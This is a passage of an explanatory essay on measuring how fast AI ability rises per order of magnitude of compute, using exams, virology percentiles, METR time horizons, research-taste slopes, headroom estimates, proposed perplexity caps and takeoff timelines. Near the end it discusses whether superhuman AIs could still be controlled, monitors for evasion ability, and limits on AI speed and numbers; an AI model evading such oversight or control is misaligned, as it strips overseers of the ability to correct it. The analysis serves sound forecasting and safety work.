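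### Reasoning models and the choice of denominator

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning models". Developers train these partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Greenblatt compared o1-preview with its successors, o1 and o3, on Codeforces (a website that ranks competitive programmers) and the AIME (a mathematics competition for strong high-school students). Each successor was about 1 SD better than the model before it on both.

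OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds it plausible that the earlier step was also about tenfold. This again gives a gain of about 1 SD per tenfold increase in compute. The steps are also about even in SDs, which favours the SD scale over the rank scale, because on the rank scale gains in SDs should get smaller near the top.

But these OOMs count only the compute that went into reinforcement learning. Each model had also gone through pretraining on a huge body of text, and that stage hardly changed. A reader of the essay asked what would happen if o3's reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pretraining. The table works this out, with pretraining as 1 unit, and adds two imaginary successors that also gain 1 SD each:

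| Step | Reinforcement learning | Total compute | OOMs of total compute | SDs per OOM of total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to o1 | 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 0.04 | 27 |
| o1 to o3 | 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| First successor | 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| Second successor | 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The gain per tenfold increase in total compute drops from 27 standard deviations to 1, even though the gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute stays constant. Measuring against total compute in 2024 would therefore have given a very high rate that couldn't last. Kokotajlo argues similarly in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that progress probably sped up from 2024 because companies expanded reinforcement learning from a low base, and that it should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget.

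Effective compute is the amount of compute the *old* method would have needed to match the new model, and neither denominator quite measures it. If pretraining alone would have needed 100 times the compute to match o3 at programming, then o3 is two orders of magnitude ahead in effective compute, even though training it took only twice as much compute. Total compute leaves out this improvement in method, so using it as the denominator makes the rate look too high.

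Greenblatt thinks that counting only reinforcement learning underestimates the rate just slightly, because most of the improvement on contest problems comes from that stage. This seems right for contests, but it also means that the figure of 1 SD per OOM describes training aimed at the tested skill, in fields where a computer can mark the answers. A computer can't as easily mark a lawyer's judgement or a biologist's choice of experiment, so an OOM of compute might improve those skills much less.

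### Comparing models with professionals

Most people who take these exams are students, while ASI has to surpass the best professionals. A virology test provides a better comparison, because it reports what share of expert virologists each model outscores:

| Model | Correct answers | Percentile among experts | SDs above the median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.18 |
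| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.4% | 61st | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | 69th | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | 33.6% | 75th | 0.67 |
| o1 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.23 |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.55 |

Another reader of Greenblatt's essay fitted a line through these results and found a gain of 0.9 SDs a year. The gain rises to 1.1 after correcting the release date of GPT-4 Turbo, which the reader listed as June 2023 instead of November 2023. These gains equal 0.75 to 0.95 SDs per OOM if effective compute grew at the ordinary pace of 1.2 OOMs a year, or 0.5 to 0.7 if it grew by 1.7 OOMs a year.

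So the comparison with professionals roughly agrees with the exam results. It also shows that a high percentile doesn't necessarily mean a high score, since o3 outscored 94% of the experts while getting more than half the questions wrong. The questions cover many specialties within virology, so a model that has read about all of them has an advantage over experts who each work in one or two.

Like the brain estimates, the exam results mix SDs of the general population with SDs of a profession, so the estimated gain could be too low or too high. If a profession recruits only people at least 1 SD above the general median, its spread is less than half the general population's, so a gain of 1 general SD would equal 2.2 of the profession's SDs. But exam results may also overstate the gain, because exam skill is only part of professional skill. An AI that has become much better at reading contracts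 may still be poor at deciding which clauses to dispute.

Some of the gain may also come from memorisation. If exam questions or close copies appear in the training text, a model can recall answers instead of working them out. Comparing two models removes part of this error, because both may have seen the same questions. But larger models memorise more, so some of the error remains and makes the rate look too high.

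The percentile method also fails as models improve. If the virology trend continued at 0.9 SDs a year, the best models of December 2026 would be about 3 SDs above the median expert, a level that only one virologist in 800 reaches. Confirming this would take a comparison group of well over a thousand virologists. Likewise, the AIME is no longer a useful measure of AI that solves open mathematical problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay challenging for years now do so for only months, and that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts.

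### Placing people on an AI scale

One way to get around saturation is to combine many tests into one scale and then place people on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the frontier at 161, rising by 15 points a year. These points have no fixed value in human SDs, so converting them requires human test results.

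*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates when the best models reach different levels of human expertise on technical and scientific benchmarks. It estimates that they passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, and should reach top performers around October 2027. If the domain expert is a profession's median member, the top performer is 3 to 5 SDs higher, and AI passed the domain expert in mid-2025, then AI would cover that distance in about 2.3 years. That is 2.7 OOMs at the ordinary pace, or 1.1 to 1.8 SDs per OOM. However, most of that period was still a forecast, and a "top performer" on a benchmark may be well short of the best person in a profession.

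A follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), abandons the single scale. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, and no single ranking can produce both results. The new version gives every model and human group four separate abilities. As of late August 2026 it found:

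| Ability | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic work (long practical tasks) | Level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Above average people, below experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
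| Older question-answering tests | Below people, but nobody had run these tests on recent models | None |

The row for fluid intelligence is already becoming outdated. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, one of the three puzzle benchmarks that define that ability, according to ARC Prize.

On the science ability, every model since 2023 scores above every human group, from average people to committees of experts. The post attributes this to the tests, which reward breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. On one chemistry test, domain experts average 43% and the best model scores 81%. A rate of gain in general ability calculated from this test would be far too high, because the models' lead comes from breadth of recall, which human scientists don't compete on.

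The positions of the human groups are also uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, so the fit needs extra assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs produced a different answer, in which the best models hadn't yet reached the average person on abstract puzzles and were about to pass every human group on agentic work. The best models' results were the same in all ten runs, but the results for the human groups and 18 older or smaller models varied.

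### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model succeeds at half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person one hour, its time horizon is one hour. Unlike an exam, this scale has no maximum score.

To convert growth in the time horizon into a rate of ability gain, we need to know how many human SDs each doubling corresponds to. The only available figure comes from the discussion of Greenblatt's essay, where one participant would "wildly guess" about 0.7 SDs if software engineers were ranked by the longest tasks they can manage. The participant doubted that the conversion would mean much, because the AIs of the time were much worse than mediocre professionals and had a different mix of skills.

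The guess gives the following rates when we combine it with different measures of compute:

| Evidence | Growth in time horizon | Growth in compute | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT models | 3.2× | 10× training compute | 1.2 |
| Models from several developers | 5× | 10× training compute | 1.6 |
| OpenAI, 2018–2025 | about 10× | 10× research and training compute | 2.3 |
| Frontier models, long-run trend | 3.3× a year | 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year | 1.0 |
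| Frontier models, 2024–2025 | 10× a year | 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year | 1.9 |

The first two rows come from *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, which matched METR's results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Neither row separates the effect of compute from that of better methods: one later model in the data had a much longer time horizon than GPT-3.5 with roughly the same training compute. If software improvements add 0.5 OOMs of effective compute for every 0.7 OOMs of training compute, as the ordinary pace implies, the two rates fall to 0.7 and 0.9 SDs per OOM. The data also lack compute figures for o1, o3 and several other leading models, because their developers haven't disclosed them.

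The third row uses a broader denominator. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's total compute for training and experiments grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons. The paper's theory predicts that slower growth in compute would slow the growth of time horizons in proportion. *METR Time Horizons* cites evidence against such a fixed link, since time horizons grew tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025 while growth in compute didn't speed up. It attributes the faster growth in time horizons to new methods such as reinforcement learning, which used only a fraction of total training compute.

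All five rows depend on the 0.7, which can't be constant. If AI eventually does better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon becomes infinite while its ability is still finite. Each doubling of the time horizon must then add fewer and fewer SDs. The AI Futures Project expects the doublings to speed up for this reason, but nobody knows by how much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing only the setting for this speed-up can move the project's forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049, and says time horizon is probably too poorly defined to determine that setting.

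The measurements also have practical problems. Kokotajlo points out that the people who set the human times on METR's longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who timed the shorter ones, so a longer time horizon partly reflects a comparison with more skilled people. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and time, and Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have to stop measuring time horizons by 2027.

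Task length may also be the wrong thing to measure above human level. *10x more training compute* defines a "weak ASI" as one that can complete tasks that take a person 100 years, and a "strong ASI" as one that can complete 5,000-year tasks. If the paper's trend continues, a weak ASI would need about 10³⁵ FLOP and a strong ASI about 10³⁷. But a hundred ordinary engineers can do a hundred years of work in one year. An AI that does the same has great stamina and organisation, but it may still have no ideas that the best human couldn't have had.

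### The slope of research taste

The AI Futures Project models an AI's research taste, measured in human SDs, as rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The slope of that line, which the forecasters call the taste slope, strongly affects how fast takeoff goes. They set it by looking at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of metrics, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Like Greenblatt's estimate, it therefore depends on which tests are chosen and on uncertain compute figures.

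In August 2026 Lifland raised the median estimate of the slope from 2.1 to 2.3. A second forecaster, Brendan Halstead, chose 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept an earlier estimate of 3. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists these numbers without a unit, which makes a large difference to their meaning:

| If the slope is in SDs per | A slope of 2.1 is | A slope of 3 is |
|---|---|---|
| OOM of effective compute | 2.1 SDs per OOM | 3 SDs per OOM |
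| Year of progress at 1.2 OOMs a year | 1.8 SDs per OOM | 2.5 SDs per OOM |
| Year of progress at 1.7 OOMs a year | 1.2 SDs per OOM | 1.8 SDs per OOM |
| Doubling of effective compute | 7 SDs per OOM | 10 SDs per OOM |

The last row is higher than even the main estimate from brain size, and far higher than anything in the exam results. On every other reading, the forecasters expect taste to improve at least as fast as Greenblatt expects ability in general to improve, and possibly two or three times as fast.

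Lifland's increase followed an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks where the right choice can be verified. On Anthropic's own TASTE benchmark, the best model was still well behind experienced researchers, perhaps because TASTE relies on researchers' opinions rather than verified results. A test of today's AI provides little information about the ability rate without comparable results for earlier models. Running the P-Zero tasks on several generations of models would provide those results and be the most relevant measurement of the ability rate so far.

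### Is the rate steady?

Dividing a gap of 10 SDs by one rate assumes that each OOM adds about as much ability as the last. Ho and colleagues provide some support for this. Their capability scores rise in a straight line over time, by about 0.6 points a year, even though their method uses no information about dates or compute. Training compute grew at a steady rate over the same period, so steady gains per OOM are the simplest explanation. Their fitted slope of 0.39 points per OOM implies that effective compute grew by about 1.5 OOMs a year, which is within the range of other estimates.

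Epoch AI reported that progress on its index nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tests eight kinds of curve on such data, including a single straight line and separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. If the speed-up is real, either each OOM of effective compute started to add more ability, or better methods started to add more OOMs each year. The ability gained per OOM has almost doubled in the first case and hasn't changed in the second.

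Test scores can't decide between the two, because researchers infer software efficiency from how well models perform. The AI Futures Project, for example, now defines the index as linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so every OOM adds the same number of points. Its forecasters admit that effective compute has to be based on some measure of capability, and that summing up training in one number is "increasingly fraught". Estimates of the gap between two models can therefore differ a lot. GPT-5 is about 2.7 OOMs ahead of GPT-4 according to the slope fitted by Ho and colleagues, and about 4 ahead according to the AI Futures Project's model. If GPT-5 scored 3 SDs higher than GPT-4 on some exam, the gain would be 1.1 SDs per OOM by the first estimate and 0.75 by the second.

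The exams, the contests and the virology test all give roughly 1 SD per OOM, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Each figure depends on a guess at the number of OOMs, and people chose the tests partly because models were making visible progress on them. The average therefore leaves out tests on which models had already outperformed everyone or hadn't begun to improve. A range of 0.5 to 2 SDs per OOM seems fair for skills that developers can train and test easily, which puts ASI 5 to 20 OOMs above the best human in those skills. The rate could be even lower for the skills that improve most slowly.

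Greenblatt also suggests a method that doesn't need effective compute. A company could record when its AI matches its median researcher and when it matches its best few, and use the time between them as the unit. In Greenblatt's example, AI takes two years to cover that gap of 3 SDs, so another five years at the same pace would add 2.5 such gaps, or 7.5 SDs. The company would have to correct for any speed-up from AI helping with the research. If AI covers the gap in one year while tripling the pace of progress, the gap is worth three years at the pace without AI's help, and five more years at that pace would add only 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs. But nobody can take these measurements until AI is close to automating the research.

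## Ability above the best humans and its limits

Nearly all the ability rates so far come from inside the human range. ASI, at 10 SDs above the best person in a large profession, lies entirely outside it. Small changes in the rate above the human range greatly change how much effective compute ASI requires. At a steady 1.2 SDs per OOM, ASI is 8.3 OOMs above the best human. If each OOM adds 10% less ability than the one before, the distance is 17 OOMs. If each adds 12% less, the total gain never reaches 10 SDs, however much effective compute is added.

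### Will the gains continue?

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect large gains to continue, mainly because they see no sharp fall in returns near the top of the human range and no reason to think that humans are close to the limits of intelligence. The brain has known inefficiencies. The first AIs to automate AI research may learn even less efficiently than people do, in which case the brain is proof that more efficient learning is possible.

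The paper also uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. A pyramid that has stood for millennia, for example, will probably stand for millennia more. It would be an odd coincidence if the best person anyone has measured were exactly at the limit of human ability. By analogy with Lindy's law, the best possible human might be about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their more ordinary peers.

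It would be a coincidence if the limit of ability fell exactly at the best human, but a limit only slightly higher would avoid that, so it need not be 10 standard deviations higher. The spread among people is weak evidence of how much room lies above them. On Zener's curve for scientific output, people differ tenfold, yet there is hardly any room above the best of them. Game-playing programs are better evidence of such room because they kept improving after they passed the human champions, though they had exact rules and unlimited practice.

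Gains could shrink for several reasons. Some tasks, such as draughts, have a best possible result. A test can also have a ceiling that the underlying skill doesn't. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that a model can't get much above 93% without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If scores level off near that point, it doesn't show that ability has stopped growing.

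Data may run short too. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the 2025 paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has recently. The paper calls this arguably aggressive, since developers may have to start spending a lot of compute on producing high-quality data. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training AI on its own interactions with simulations and the real world. That seems easier for programming than for biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

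Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes for how capability could grow with effective compute. It could grow in proportion to compute, or each equal step in capability could take a multiple of the compute that the last one took. A constant number of SDs per OOM is already the second, slower case. They expect growth to level off eventually, as it does in other finite systems, but nobody knows at what point.

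Each OOM might also take more research to find, even if it adds as many SDs as before. This second kind of decline is easy to confuse with the first. It wouldn't widen the gap, but it could slow progress across it or stop that progress partway. Most published estimates of the room for improvement are about how many OOMs are left to find.

### Estimates of the headroom

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times as good as the best human at choosing experiments. In their survey, the estimated gap between a company's median researcher and its best was a factor of 3.25. A factor of 1,000 is nearly six of these gaps multiplied together, which is about three times as many gaps above the best human as a SIAR.

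They guess that the best researcher on a thousand or a million Earths would account for only about a factor of ten of this. The other factor of 100 has to come from minds no human could have, with different sizes, architectures and learning algorithms. They compare themselves on this question to a caveman who wades into the sea until it is too deep to stand, then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

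Davidson and Houlden estimate the room in OOMs of training efficiency. Their starting point is AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The calculation goes like this:

1. A brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.
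2. If the AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, it learns 4 OOMs less efficiently than a person. Davidson and Houlden allow for anything from 2 to 6.
3. Human learning is not perfect either, so they list ways to improve on it and guess how much each is worth.

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10× |
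| Better-quality data | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the advantages of different people | 3–10× |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10× |
| All seven multiplied | about 10⁴–10¹⁴ |

Davidson and Houlden considered 14 OOMs extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlapped, so they cut the top figure to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs it takes to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

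The largest item comes from a rule for training language models, which do best with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. The brain is severely short of data by this rule, though Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow a completely different one. Without this item, the others total between 3 and 9 OOMs.

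These estimates can be criticized as guesswork, and the paper admits to "a fair amount" of it. Known physics hardly helps determine whether better data could be worth up to 300 times or 3,000. Six of the seven low guesses are a factor of 3, and if they were 1.5 instead, the low total would fall from 4 OOMs to 2. Raising each of the high guesses tenfold would add 7 OOMs to the high total. History gives some reason to doubt the high end, since the biggest gain in training efficiency that the paper cites is 2 OOMs in three years. The list is still useful because anyone who thinks there is almost no room above human learning has to explain why none of the seven items would help much.

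Takeoff models also need a cap on software efficiency, and their default caps differ by 8 orders of magnitude. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Epoch AI's GATE model lets software become at most 10⁴ times as efficient as it was in 2025, which they consider far too low. Davidson's 2023 model allows a factor of 10¹².

These limits determine whether better software could reach ASI without more chips. At Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM, GATE's limit of 4 OOMs would add 4.8 SDs, less than half the distance from the best human to ASI, and some of those OOMs would be used up before AI reached human level. Davidson's 12 OOMs would be enough if most of them remained at that point.

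Whether 6 to 16 OOMs of software progress is enough to reach ASI depends on the ability rate. Davidson and Houlden put their starting AI at roughly the level of the hundredth-best researcher in the world. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, that is 9.2 OOMs from ASI, and about two thirds of their range is above this figure. At 2 SDs per OOM, ASI is only 5.5 OOMs away, so even the low end of the range is enough. At 0.5 SDs per OOM, it is 22 OOMs away, which is more than the high end of the range.

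### When old methods can't catch up

There are two ways to measure how much a better algorithm is worth. *Measuring down* means finding how much less compute the new algorithm needs to match the old one's best result. *Measuring up* means giving both algorithms the same compute, then finding how much extra the old one would need to match the new one's more capable model.

The two ways of measuring an algorithmic improvement agree only if both algorithms gain equally from extra compute. Suppose a lab has 4 OOMs of compute above some starting point. Its old algorithm gains 1 SD per OOM and reaches 4 SDs, while its new one gains 1.5 SDs per OOM and reaches 6 SDs. The new algorithm needs only 2.7 OOMs to reach 4 SDs, so the improvement is worth 1.3 OOMs when measured down. The old algorithm would need 6 OOMs to reach 6 SDs, so the improvement is worth 2 OOMs when measured up.

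Software progress is mostly measured downward, by how much less compute new methods need to match an old model. This is because training a small model to an old standard is cheap, while nobody wants to pay for a giant training run with outdated methods. The gap to superintelligence has to be measured upward, by how much more compute old methods would need to match a better model. Davidson and Houlden's 6 to 16 OOMs are also measured upward, and they think the room for downward gains could be much smaller. No method could train a human-level AI with only the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

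Measuring up fails completely if the old algorithm can never catch up. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of Magnus Carlsen. They think he would never be as good as the top chess programs, even after studying for billions of years. If each tenfold increase in study added a steady 200 Elo points, about what programs gain from a tenfold increase in speed, going from 30 years of study to a billion (7.5 OOMs) would add 1,500 points. That would put Carlsen more than 800 points above Stockfish's 2021 rating. Few people would believe that, because a brain has limited speed and memory, so at some point more study stops helping. The gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is infinite when measured in years of human study, even though Stockfish runs on a home computer.

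Effective compute has the same problem, because it is defined by how much compute an older method would need. Suppose that with today's methods, each OOM halves the remaining distance to a ceiling 6 SDs above the best human. A new method then has the following value:

| Ability of the new AI, in SDs above the best human | OOMs that today's methods would need |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 |
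| 5.99 | 9.2 |
| 6 or more | Infinitely many |

Going from 5.9 to 5.99 SDs takes more OOMs than the first 5 SDs, although it makes almost no difference to what the AI can do. Getting past 6 looks impossible on this scale, even though it may take only one good idea.

The same problem appears at the extreme end of Davidson and Houlden's forecast. They think that 30 years of progress in one year would take either 30 OOMs of efficiency gains or, more plausibly, a new paradigm that allows massive progress without much more effective compute. But if old methods would need vastly more compute to match the new paradigm, then by the usual definition the paradigm is itself a vast increase in effective compute. The increase is small only if it is measured from the new paradigm as the baseline. Two forecasters could therefore agree about what will happen and still give very different figures for the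 gap.

The gap also depends on what counts as the old method. If Carlsen studied chess for billions of years, he could invent Stockfish's algorithm and work through it on paper, which would bring him to Stockfish's level. Similarly, if "today's methods" include using today's AI to search for better ones, any method that search would find is a finite distance away.

Measuring researchers by the value of their work doesn't avoid the problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to make discoveries that people never could, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. AI would then be infinitely faster than people at that research. They aren't sure how to handle this and suggest reading the millionfold speed-up in their scenario as a rough average over fields where the ratio is finite and fields where it isn't.

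### Proofs that people hadn't found

The first evidence of general-purpose AI surpassing human achievements comes from mathematics. Besides the result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up calculations. They also mention a single batch of hundreds of manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs.

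These results count against a ceiling at the human level, at least in mathematics, even for models that start by imitating human writing.

It is much harder to say how far the models are above the best mathematicians. When a model solves an open problem, the best living mathematician might have solved it with five more years of work, or it might have been beyond any human. Earlier failures to solve the problem don't show which is true, so the model's success can't be converted into SDs. Successes also get far more attention than failures, so a list of solved problems probably overstates how reliably the models can solve such problems.

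Much of the achievement may also come from scale. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 440 years of work for one person, or more than four years for a field of 100 specialists. If each agent also thought 5 times as fast as a person, as Greenblatt guesses for future AI researchers, the specialists would need 22 years. The proof might therefore have come from agents far better than any human, or from agents no better than a good specialist who did enough work, provided the work divided well. This difference hardly matters under DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, which counts a whole collective as one system, but it is decisive under the AI Futures Project's definition.

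Even a model that was clearly several standard deviations above the best mathematicians would provide only limited evidence about fields where a computer can't check the answers.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how smart AI may become relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they want leading AI companies to agree on these limits and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it had exactly the intended goals.

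Such a limit needs a scale. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one eight days earlier: Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI tests its models on internal code excluded from their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

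In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the recent pace, the loss would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70.

Perplexity doesn't require anyone to choose which exams to include, but it misses everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

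Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is the one Mowshowitz noticed, and Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own index of capability to show how large it is:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
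|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. If these points are similar in size to those on Epoch AI's index, where the frontier rises by 15 a year, perplexity misses about a year and a half of progress. It even puts GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, although o3 is the more capable model by 12 points.

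Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

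In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress, using reasoning models with published parameters. At a fixed perplexity, their capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

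A more basic difficulty with setting a limit relative to people is that the loss scale has no human reference point. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A cap at 0.70 would limit how well a model predicts OpenAI's code. Turning that into a limit on how far AI may exceed the best humans would require working out how many SDs each step in loss is worth, with the same uncertainty as for effective compute.

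## From the size of the gap to years of takeoff

The ability rates from language models (1.2 SDs per order of magnitude, or OOM), AlphaGo Zero (4) and human brain size (6) imply very different takeoff times. For each rate, the table gives the gap in OOMs of effective compute and the years needed to cross it. These figures are simple calculations, not published forecasts, and the years assume that effective compute grows at its ordinary pace of 1.2 OOMs a year.

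| Ability rate | SIAR: 6.2 SDs above the best of 1,000 researchers | ASI: 10 SDs above the best of 2 million professionals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 SDs per OOM | 5.2 OOMs, 4.3 years | 8.3 OOMs, 6.9 years |
| 4 SDs per OOM | 1.6 OOMs, 1.3 years | 2.5 OOMs, 2.1 years |
| 6 SDs per OOM | 1.0 OOMs, 0.9 years | 1.7 OOMs, 1.4 years |

The choice of anchor alone moves ASI from 17 months away to seven years away, before AI speeds up any of the research.

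The rows also differ in how many copies of the AI a company ends up with. Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM comes with 3 times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed for every OOM, so after 8.3 OOMs the company could run about 9,000 times as many copies, each 6 times as fast. If it used each OOM only to raise ability, at 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, it would reach ASI after 7.1 to 7.7 OOMs. The AlphaGo Zero rate describes one network that trains for longer, so the number of copies and their speed stay the same. An AI that scaled like a brain would need more compute to run as it grew, so a company that reached ASI at 6 SDs per OOM could run about a fiftieth as many copies on the same chips.

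All the figures are based on an AI that starts equal to the best human and improves at a constant rate. They also depend on a growing supply of chips. Without that growth, the ordinary pace would be only about 0.5 OOMs a year, all from software, and 8.3 OOMs would take about 17 years.

### The first year after full automation

Greenblatt expects AI to cross the gap much faster than it would at the ordinary pace of progress. Greenblatt's median forecast, in an essay for Redwood Research, is 6 OOMs of progress, or 5 ordinary years' worth, in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, if the company goes as fast as it can. An ordinary year assumes that the company's chips and staff keep growing at their usual rate, so the same progress would take more than five years if they stayed fixed.

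At 1.2 SDs per OOM, the first year's 6 OOMs would leave the AI about 6 SDs above the best humans in most research fields, nearly 4 SDs short of ASI. The company would cover the remaining 3.2 or so OOMs in another six months at the first year's pace, or in two and a half years if progress fell back to the ordinary pace. Above about 1.8 SDs per OOM, the AI would reach ASI within the first year, because 6 OOMs would then cover the 11 SDs between its starting level and ASI.

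Falling short of the definition may not matter much in practice. Greenblatt thinks the AIs at the end of that year would together vastly outcompete the rest of the world at cognitive work. Greenblatt gives about a 50% chance that within a year they could bring technological progress as transformative as building things atom by atom, and thinks people probably couldn't control them with methods like today's. An AI only 4 SDs above the best humans might just barely be controllable, with strict limits on its speed and numbers and a lot of human auditing. On this view, the most dangerous part of takeoff could come well before 10 SDs.

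### Three years of progress in one, or ten

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden forecast roughly the same period but hold the supply of chips fixed. Their starting AI, with 30 copies for every researcher, each 30 times as fast, supplies 900 times as much research labour. Research speeds up by much less than that because experiments still share the same chips and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. In their simple economic model, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up software progress 5.5 times, and having 30 times as many copies speeds it up another 2.8 times, for a total of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then.

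They then ran a simulation many times, drawing at random the initial speed-up, the room left for better software, and how steeply further improvements get harder to find:

| Progress from software alone | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

These are years of total progress at the recent rate, which Davidson and Houlden put at about 1 OOM of effective compute per year. They assume that software and chips have each supplied half of recent progress, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of progress at its recent rate to match three years of progress in both.

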